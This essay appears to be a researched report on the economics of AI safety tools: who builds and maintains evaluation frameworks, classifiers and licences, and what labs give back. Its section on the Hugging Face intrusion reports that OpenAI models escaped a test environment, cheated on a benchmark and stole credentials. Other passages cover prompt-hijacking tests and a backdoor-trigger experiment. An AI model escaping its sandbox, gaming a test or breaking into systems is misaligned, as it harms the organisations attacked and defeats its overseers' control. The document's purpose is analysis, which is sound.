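AISI, a taxpayer-funded part of the British government, released Inspect, a toolkit for running and scoring tests of AI models, in May 2024. According to its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Inspect's code has had more than 240 contributors, and a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, one of the organisations that tested Inkling, gave up its own testing software after trying Inspect for three months. It said some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build.

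The Decoder reported that Anthropic built Petri, its tool for automated behaviour tests, on Inspect. According to Mitchell, Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Part of Anthropic's safety testing has therefore run on Inspect, which the British government paid for.

The government has also benefited from frontier labs' work. AISI listed frontier labs among the contributors to Inspect's code in an early announcement, and it has used Petri in its own research. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, founded Meridian Labs, the non-profit that took over Petri from Anthropic. Meridian Labs now develops Petri with AISI's red team, according to its *Inspect Petri*.

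### Datasets, training methods and biology tests

Researchers at UC San Diego built the ToxicChat dataset from messages people sent to an open chatbot called Vicuna. Meta used the dataset to test Llama Guard, and OpenAI used it to test gpt-oss-safeguard. Both companies gave their classifiers away, so smaller developers also benefited from the dataset.

In 2023, Stanford researchers introduced DPO, the cheap training method that Hugging Face used in its version of constitution-style training. Meta adopted DPO for the Llama 3 chat models, partly to strengthen their safety training, and cited the Stanford paper. The funding for DPO and StrongREJECT is harder to trace than the funding for Inspect, because academics usually combine salaries, fellowships and grants from several sources.

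Labs also need specialists to write tests of dangerous biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports results on 350 virology questions from the non-profit SecureBio and on 108 questions adapted from ProtocolQA, a dataset by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each ProtocolQA question is about how to fix a serious error in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI made the questions harder by removing the multiple-choice options, then had 19 scientists with PhDs answer them. The scientists' consensus score was 54 percent, and every model in the comparison scored lower. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic has used biology tests from SecureBio and the company Faculty.

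Some of these arrangements are more like buying a tool than using a public one. For example, OpenAI made another set of biology questions with Gryphon Scientific and has kept it unpublished so that models cannot learn the answers.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has relied heavily on public tests. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports results on AgentHarm, which measures how often a model completes malicious tasks using tools, and AgentDojo, which tests whether planted instructions can hijack a model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) uses both again, and xAI cites the researchers who made them. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* adds CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that also appears in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. When two labs report results on the same outside test, readers can compare their models at least roughly, which they cannot do with each lab's private tests.

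### The charge of co-optation

*If open source is to win, it must go public* calls the labs' use of such work "closed-source co-optation". It argues that contributors to open projects believe they are building something shared but may be helping a few companies with closed models become more powerful.

Its main example is coding agents such as Claude Code. A volunteer who uses one to fix a bug in a free software library explains the problem, rejects bad attempts and pastes in error messages. Besides fixing the library, this gives the company that runs the agent a detailed record of how a skilled programmer works, which could be valuable training data. The volunteer could use the same model through an open-source program, but this can cost several times as much as the company's subscription.

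The terms are also uneven, because OpenAI can use a public dataset to improve its models but forbids other companies from using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

The charge is more convincing for coding agents than for safety tests. OpenAI's use of StrongREJECT took nothing away from other users, and Souly and colleagues wrote that jailbreak research helps companies find weaknesses they can fix. Allaire says he created Inspect so that governments, researchers and labs could work together. In both cases the lab used the tool roughly as its publisher had hoped, as small firms do when they install Llama Guard. But a volunteer who chooses a coding agent because it is cheap has not clearly agreed to donate a record of their work.

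StrongREJECT's replacement is more troubling because, if labs learn from public tests and then move to better private ones, everyone else will be left with tests that no longer challenge the best models. But there are good reasons to keep some tests private. Developers can train on a public test, and a collection of effective jailbreaks would help attackers. Souly and colleagues limited StrongREJECT to requests that someone with no expertise could answer within an hour using Google, so that publishing them would do little harm. As a result, the test cannot cover the most dangerous requests. They also warned that its 313 prompts were too few to measure a model's robustness on their own.

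### What the labs give in return

Labs fund some outside research. In December 2023, for example, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for work on the safety of AI systems more capable than people. Some labs also let outside evaluators use their models for free, sometimes with credits worth $1,000 or more. But *If open source is to win, it must go public* argues that labs can monitor this access and withdraw it, and that evaluators often can't check which version of a model they are testing.

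Publishing models and research tools gives outsiders more independence. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of small networks that break down the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 models into parts that people can often interpret. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* cites it as an example of a release that could greatly benefit safety research in the long run. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta helped write the paper, so it is not entirely neutral on this point.

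When a lab hires an academic who wrote a public test, it funds more safety research and may publish some of it, as OpenAI did with Watkins's work on gpt-oss. But the university loses someone who might have written a harder version for everyone to use.

Governments also help labs directly with safety. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' models before and after release, and developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The public pays for this work, which improves private products, but it also benefits if those products become safer.

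### Research that needs open weights

Open-weight models also contribute, because they allow some kinds of safety research that outsiders can't do on a closed model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* points out that some online services don't reveal the probability behind a classifier's verdict, so researchers can't calculate certain standard measures of accuracy. Other experiments require changing the model itself. Chacón Menke and Tan, for example, needed the weights to suppress their models' refusals.

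*Position*, the paper proposing that labs release small "analog" models, collects evidence that findings from small models carry over to larger ones. In one experiment, researchers took a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and found an adjustment to its internal activity that almost stopped the trigger from working. When they translated the adjustment for two larger open-weight models, the trigger's success rate in those models fell from about 100 percent to under 5 percent. This experiment and a related one used less than $80 of computing time.

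If such methods work on frontier models, labs will get very cheap safety research from outsiders. But the largest model in the first experiment had only 3 billion parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about models hundreds of times larger. One of the paper's authors led that experiment.

The paper estimates that an analog model with 8 billion parameters would cost a lab $92,759 to make and host, about 0.1 percent of the cost of training a frontier model. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, the model would be an inexpensive way for a lab to support the researchers whose methods it uses.

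### GLM-5.2 and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate an attack on its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software. Over a weekend, the agent collected login credentials and moved into several internal systems. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

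Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agent had done. It first tried closed frontier models through their paid online services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which had to include real attack commands. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then used its own computers to run a version of GLM-5.2 that NVIDIA had compressed. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attack data and credentials never left the company.

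On 21 July, five days after the disclosure, OpenAI revealed that its own models had been involved in the attack. Axios reported that the models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's later report on the incident, according to Fortune (2026).

Supporters of open models quickly cited the case. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks as saying that safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform. Hugging Face chief executive Clem Delangue said open models had let the company work without asking for permission. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the intrusion, but Hugging Face's disclosure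 describes using it only for the analysis. Hugging Face and NVIDIA both have a commercial interest in open models.

Hugging Face's own conclusion was more cautious. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, and wrote that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". This seems right, because a lab could approve known security teams in advance instead of weakening its safeguards for everyone. GLM-5.2 was useful because it would work with attack code, which also makes it useful to attackers.

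### Why the accounts do not balance

In most of these exchanges, large labs received tools from outside groups. The table below lists five of them, with what the lab later published.

| Tool | Made by | Used by | What the lab published |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere | OpenAI | Test scores, with citations |
| Inspect | British government | Anthropic | Petri |
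| ToxicChat | Researchers at UC San Diego | Meta and OpenAI | Free safety classifiers |
| DPO | Researchers at Stanford | Meta | Llama 3's weights |
| ProtocolQA | FutureHouse | OpenAI | Scores from human experts for comparison |

The entries in the last column are not repayments. Meta would probably have released Llama 3's weights even if it had invented DPO itself. The value of either side's contributions is also hard to estimate. Inspect saved Apollo months of work, but nobody seems to have estimated how much it saved Anthropic.

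The tools also have mixed origins. Of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts, 221 are original, 89 come from six earlier collections, and three come from OpenAI's GPT-4 system card. The researchers also used OpenAI's models to remove near-duplicates and sort the prompts into categories. A later extension, described in the *StrongREJECT documentation*, uses Meta's Llama Guard to estimate how dangerous each question is.

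ToxicChat contains messages that users sent to Vicuna, a chatbot built by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Meta and OpenAI have both used the dataset, which their own models indirectly made possible.

Harm is even harder to include. OpenAI distributes free safety classifiers through Hugging Face, but its models also broke into Hugging Face's systems. Z.ai helped with the investigation by releasing GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model with few safeguards, and a count of safety tools would miss that contribution. Download counts would not show whether OpenAI had made up for the intrusion, and GLM-5.2's usefulness to one defender cannot cancel out the help it may have given to attackers.

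We can still judge a particular case by what the borrower could reasonably have done. OpenAI could probably publish part of its new jailbreak test, or release an older version once it was no longer useful for testing its models. A ten-person firm that runs StrongREJECT on its chatbot has no comparable test to share, though it could report a prompt that the grader scored wrongly.

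## What the releasing labs get in return and who pays for upkeep

A lab can gain from giving away a safety tool even if the developers who use it send back no corrections. These gains reduce the lab's net cost and help predict whether it will keep the tool up to date, since a lab that no longer benefits has little reason to keep paying for upkeep. The labs have stated some of their motives publicly, but outsiders have to infer the rest from what the labs sell and what they ask of governments.

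### What the labs say they want

OpenAI gave the most concrete reason for releasing a tool. It released gpt-oss-safeguard as a research preview to get feedback and improve it. Before the release, the chat platform Discord, the companies SafetyKit and Tomoro, and the non-profit ROOST tried early versions. ROOST also helped find out what developers needed and write the instructions. OpenAI would otherwise have had to do more of this work itself.

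Meta's reasons in 2023 were broader. It expected collaboration on safety to build trust in AI developers, and it wanted to standardise how the industry made and used safety tools. By then people had downloaded its Llama models more than 100 million times, so Meta had a lot to lose if businesses came to see open models as unsafe. The release also had a political use from the start, because Meta presented CyberSec Eval as a way to address some of the risks named in AI companies' commitments to the White House.

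Meta had mixed success in setting standards. It worked with HELM, a Stanford project that compares language models, to include Meta's tests in HELM's benchmarks. But Meta's six harm categories were not widely adopted, and it now follows the MLCommons list of harms. Meta had collaborators in the MLCommons working group on safety, so it may have influenced that list, though other companies influenced it too.

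No lab lists a better reputation among its aims, but OpenAI's launch of gpt-oss-safeguard suggests that this was one of them. According to ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, ROOST and OpenAI presented the model at the Paris Peace Forum, on a panel with the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. This was good publicity, but nobody seems to have measured whether it brought OpenAI any customers or goodwill.

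### What their businesses suggest

Meta probably also gave away filters to get more people to use its chat models. A business worried about running a free model will worry less if a free filter comes with it. Meta describes Llama Guard 4 as designed to work with the Llama 4 models, and Meta's *Llama Protections* mentions making it as easy as possible to build with its models. The filters helped others too, since OctoAI ran Llama Guard on a service that also offered Mistral's Mixtral.

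NVIDIA has a similar interest in the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition it launched in July 2026 to share security tools for AI. NVIDIA reports that Cisco's contribution, a system for controlling AI agents, is built on NVIDIA's OpenShell software, and that the security company CrowdStrike is fine-tuning one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. If more companies build on NVIDIA's free software, more of them will probably buy its chips, though NVIDIA doesn't give this as a reason for the alliance.

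The political motive is clearer. NVIDIA ended its launch announcement by asking policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets and avoid blanket restrictions on them. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) points out that the US Treasury had threatened sanctions against Chinese makers of open-weight models, and that NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and others had published their letter against a ban only a week before. Meta likewise released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer in August with a 6,500-word essay in which its chief executive argued that American restrictions were helping foreign labs, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (2026).

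Free safety tools make such arguments more persuasive, because a company can cite them when a regulator asks what it is doing about misuse. It is much harder to show that the tools changed any law. Llama Guard came out two and a half years before this dispute, so the 2026 lobbying can't explain why Meta built it.

Labs may also want to prevent accidents at other companies. If a careless firm's chatbot helped somebody commit a serious crime, customers and legislators might turn against the whole industry. The best evidence that labs will pay to reduce shared risks comes from ordinary software security. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, GitHub and Amazon Web Services to make open-source software more secure. The labs run much of this software themselves,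 so they were partly protecting their own systems. Preventing accidents elsewhere is the most speculative of the gains, because nobody seems to have counted the incidents that free safety classifiers have prevented.

### The licences as terms of exchange

A tool's licence shows what the lab asked for in return. Meta releases Llama Guard under its own licences, which have changed slightly with each generation of Llama models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

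| Condition | Llama licence (version 3.1) | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None | None |
| Very large companies | Must ask Meta for permission if they had over 700 million monthly users when the model came out | No special rule |
| Credit | Display "Built with Llama" | Keep existing notices and mark changed files |
| Name of a derived model | Must begin with "Llama" | No rule |
| Forbidden uses | Those in Meta's use policy | None |
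| Sharing improvements | Not required | Not required |

The user limit affects only a handful of companies, most of which compete with Meta for people's attention or for AI customers. Meta agreed in advance to free use by almost everybody, but kept the right to refuse the companies most able to use its work against it. This is consistent with Meta worrying about rivals and not minding small firms using its work. It also weakens the claim that small firms exploit Meta, since Meta deliberately exempted them from having to negotiate.

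Meta asks small firms for credit, but not for money, data or code. Its licence requires developers who build a model on Llama and release it to put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* therefore carries Meta's brand, although NVIDIA trained the classifier to follow NVIDIA's own list of harms. A small company that builds Llama Guard into a product for customers also has to display "Built with Llama" somewhere, such as on its website. Adding the notice would take a few minutes, and a company that leaves it out may be breaking the licence.

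Meta's use policy for Llama 4 does not grant companies based in the European Union the right to use its multimodal models. This restriction appears to cover Llama Guard 4, which can read images, so these companies may have to use an older version of Llama Guard or another developer's classifier.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, a very permissive license. Meta or Anthropic could improve the model, sell access to the result and never show OpenAI what they had changed. OpenAI hoped for feedback but did not require it, so a company can use the model for years without reporting a single error.

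Meta has since moved in the same direction. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the model's "clean Apache 2.0 license" as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old". Meta may have decided that the credit it got from the old terms was not worth the trouble they caused, though it has not said so.

### Release and maintenance

A licence to use a tool doesn't oblige the lab that released it to maintain it. ROOST describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a permanent shared resource that nobody can withdraw, and this is true of the weights. Llama Guard 4 is equally hard to withdraw because other people have uploaded their own copies, including the one with project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 Model Card*. But a lab can stop publishing new versions at any time, and a filter gets worse with age even if its weights never change, because users invent new slang and new ways around the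 rules, and chat models start to produce kinds of output that the filter wasn't trained on.

Meta seems to have stopped releasing new versions of Llama Guard, at least for now. Four main versions came out in just under 17 months, ending with Llama Guard 4 in April 2025, but there appears to have been no successor in the 19 months since. In August 2026, the menu on Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page listed Llama Guard 4 and nothing newer.

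Meta hasn't announced an end to the Llama Guard line or handed it to another organization, as Anthropic did with Petri. The Meta developer site that carries *Muse Spark 1.3* still has a safety section for the Llama protection tools and the Llama Defenders Program, which Meta set up to help selected partners use AI in their security work. So Meta is still responsible for Llama Guard, but there is little public sign that it is working on a new version.

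Meta moved its main effort to Muse Spark, a closed series, and according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), it went more than a year without releasing an open model. Llama Guard stalled over the same period, which fits the view that Meta maintained the filter to help spread its chat models. There are other possible explanations, such as a staff reorganisation or a belief that the existing version was good enough.

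Meta did not release a new filter when it returned to open models with Muse Glimmer. In the model card, reproduced in arpecious's *Optime-30B*, Meta strongly recommends deploying the model with additional guardrails but names none. The listed files are the weights, compressed copies, a vision component and a small model that speeds up writing. Meta says it tested Muse Glimmer with safeguards that filtered its inputs and outputs, so it evidently had something suitable. Such safeguards could help, since 28.4 percent of attempts to hijack the model succeeded in a version of the AgentDojo test.

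Upkeep can stop even when its total benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose that updating a classifier costs a lab $500,000 a year and brings it $600,000 a year in extra use of its chat model, so the lab pays for the updates. If the lab then loses interest in that model and its benefit falls to $200,000, it will stop. A thousand companies that each gain $2,000 a year from the updates would together lose $2 million. They could fund the work for $500 each, but no single company would pay $500,000 to keep a $2,000 benefit.

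### What users of an abandoned filter can do

LLM Guard, a different tool with a similar name, shows what happens when a maintainer leaves. It was the security company Protect AI's free collection of more than 35 scanners for problems such as leaked passwords and toxic language. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, development slowed, and on 9 July 2026 the project's code became read-only. Ben explains in *LLM Guard Is Archived* that companies can still install and run it, but nobody will fix its security holes, update it to recognise new types of password or retrain its models.

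Ben describes three options: replace each scanner with another free tool, maintain a private copy, or move the checks to a gateway that all messages pass through. Ben prefers the gateway, but works for a company that sells one. Ben also warns that a company gains nothing by copying an abandoned project without assigning anyone to maintain it, which seems right. Whichever option companies choose, Ben advises them to first list the scanners they actually use, since most use only a few.

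Llama Guard's users are in a milder version of the same position. They have several choices:

- Keep the old version and retest it regularly on their own messages, which is reasonable if their users and chat model haven't changed much.
- Fine-tune it on recent examples. This takes labelled data, and Meta has published the weights but not its red team's labels.
- Switch to a newer classifier, such as gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral. A company that has written its own policy and kept a labelled test set can take both along.
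- Use a cloud host's filter and let the host worry about replacing it. This is the easiest choice for a firm with no technical staff, though the host might not replace it either.

Switching classifiers is much easier than it was in 2024 because there are now several good free ones, so any one lab does less damage if it loses interest. The wider problem remains that each classifier needs somebody to update it.

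### ROOST

ROOST is a non-profit that tries to share the cost. It started in February 2025 with a reported $27 million from foundations and technology companies, and its early partners included Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. The money was reportedly meant to cover its first four years, so ROOST will need more by about 2029. Anyone can use what it publishes, whether or not they contributed.

By October 2025, ROOST had helped two large technology companies publish safety software, the second being OpenAI. ROOST wrote a user guide for gpt-oss-safeguard and started the ROOST Model Community, where people who use open models to moderate content can exchange test results and advice. It also planned a hackathon with OpenAI and Hugging Face for that December. A year later, the community's collection of models included the small classifier from Musubi.

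These services are useful to small companies, and some are upkeep that a lab might neglect. But OpenAI trained the model, and ROOST has not promised to retrain it if OpenAI stops maintaining it. Making a new version of a 120-billion-parameter classifier would take a lot of computing power and labelled data, and ROOST's $27 million over four years also has to pay for staff and other projects. ROOST could more easily keep a smaller model up to date or help users move to a better one.

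### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The alliance has far more members than ROOST has partners. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* reported that Microsoft, IBM and Cisco had joined at the launch on 27 July 2026, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, including Amazon. Members also include several of the smaller developers discussed earlier, among them Mistral, Naver, Reflection and Thinking Machines. Meta, which signed the letter in favour of open weights, is not on NVIDIA's list of inaugural partners.

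Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance mostly contribute by publishing tools their own employees built, rather than by giving money, and the alliance doesn't seem to have announced a shared budget. Anyone can use the tools that members have released as open source. Companies, researchers and governments can join, and the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites them to contribute tools, models or research, work on shared standards and help shape guidance for regulators.

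The many contributions include a tool from Capital One that looks for security flaws in code. Uber published key parts of the system it uses to reconstruct what AI agents did and why in more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. Mistral released Shieldstral on the day NVIDIA announced the new contributions. NVIDIA added a research framework that makes an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace.

Not all of this resulted from the alliance. Several of the tools, including Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak, existed before it did, and Mistral might well have released Shieldstral anyway. Other entries are still plans. Okta, for instance, is still developing its examples of how to control what agents may access. Borisov rightly points out in *NVIDIA and Linux Foundation Form Open Secure AI Alliance* that the alliance is a new initiative, not a complete software platform, and that its importance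 will depend on whether companies keep contributing.

Most of the work also concerns hacking and AI agents, so a company that wants a better filter for messages about self-harm would find little besides Shieldstral. No member seems to have offered to maintain Llama Guard.

A confidential exchange for reports of AI security incidents and near misses may be the most useful idea for small borrowers, though the alliance has only proposed it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, with contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members, describes an exchange that would warn those affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them. A ten-person firm whose filter let something dangerous through could then contribute by reporting it, without publishing a paper or embarrassing itself in front of its customers.

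NVIDIA ran the alliance for about five weeks. Virtualization Review's *Nvidia-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reported that the alliance moved on 2 September to the Linux Foundation, which had been a partner from the start. In *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), the foundation says it provides a neutral home where competitors can work on things they all depend on. The move should reassure companies that don't want to do unpaid work for a chip maker. But the foundation is not neutral on open weights, since it signed the same letter as NVIDIA.

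This probably matters to the labs that stayed out. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to join over concerns about people turning open-weight models into weapons, and called for mandatory safety testing of all AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members in September.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI seem willing to pay for shared security work when it does not include a campaign for open weights, so their absence does not show that they refuse to share costs. All three joined Akrites, a related Linux Foundation project that finds and fixes flaws in important open-source software, and its founding members committed staff, expertise and money.

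### Thinking Machines' credits

Thinking Machines pays for outside work more directly, by offering researchers credits of up to $50,000. Only the researchers it chooses can spend the credits, but other developers benefit if those researchers publish what they find. It isn't yet clear what the credits have produced.

Computing credits are cheaper to give than cash, because the company pays only what the computing costs it, and they also attract skilled people to its products. Credits could cover the most expensive part of a project for a researcher who wants to test whether a safety method still works after fine-tuning. They would help much less with the pharmacy's check of a filter on its own messages, because the main cost there is two and a half weeks of staff time, which credits can't pay for.

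### Licences that require sharing

A lab could instead use the licence to require contributions in return. The model is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the core of the Linux operating system. Anyone may change GPL software and use it privately, but anyone who distributes a changed version must offer its source code on the same terms. The stricter AGPL extends this requirement to companies that let people use a changed version over a network.

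The difference would matter a great deal for classifiers, because a company that fine-tunes Llama Guard usually runs the result on its own servers and never gives anyone a copy. A rule like the GPL's would therefore rarely apply, while one like the AGPL's could apply to every chatbot with a modified filter. It is also uncertain how far copyright protects model weights, so a lab might have to enforce such a rule as a contract.

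The licence would also have to define what counts as an improvement. Publishing the fine-tuned weights would let attackers study the exact filter that guards a product and practise evading it in private. Publishing the training examples could expose customers' messages. Rewritten policies and lists of wrongly flagged questions would be safer to share and might be just as useful to many developers.

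The usual objection is that companies would avoid the tool, and there is some evidence for this. Google forbids its engineers to use AGPL software because the license could require it to publish its own code. Linux is a counterexample, since companies of every size use it and many pay staff to improve it. But Linux users can keep the programs they run on it private, and few of them have a secret filter to protect.

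Suppose 1,000 companies use a classifier under a permissive licence, 50 of them fine-tune it, and five publish the result. Under a share-back licence, 300 companies stop using it, including 30 of the 50 that would have fine-tuned it, and the other 20 publish their versions. The classifier then has four times as many public improvements but 30 percent fewer users. Whether this is a good trade depends mostly on what the 300 use instead. If they install another free classifier, little is lost. If they run their chatbots with no filter, the licence has added 15 public improvements but left those companies' customers less safe.

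Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard are both available under Apache 2.0, so most companies would probably switch to one of them rather than accept a share-back licence. This weakens the objection about safety, but it also makes the licence less useful, because the companies with the most valuable improvements to hide would leave first. A share-back licence would work best for a tool with no good substitute, such as a classifier for a language that nobody else covers. The developers of such tools tend to be small groups, which may care more about getting the tool used than about receiving improvements.

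A narrower rule could place obligations only on large companies. Meta's licence already treats companies with more than 700 million users differently, and a lab could set a revenue threshold above which companies must report serious failures or help pay for updates. The tool would no longer count as open source under the usual definition, which forbids discrimination between users. But the retailer with no AI engineers could still use it for free, while a company like Alibaba would have to contribute or build its own.
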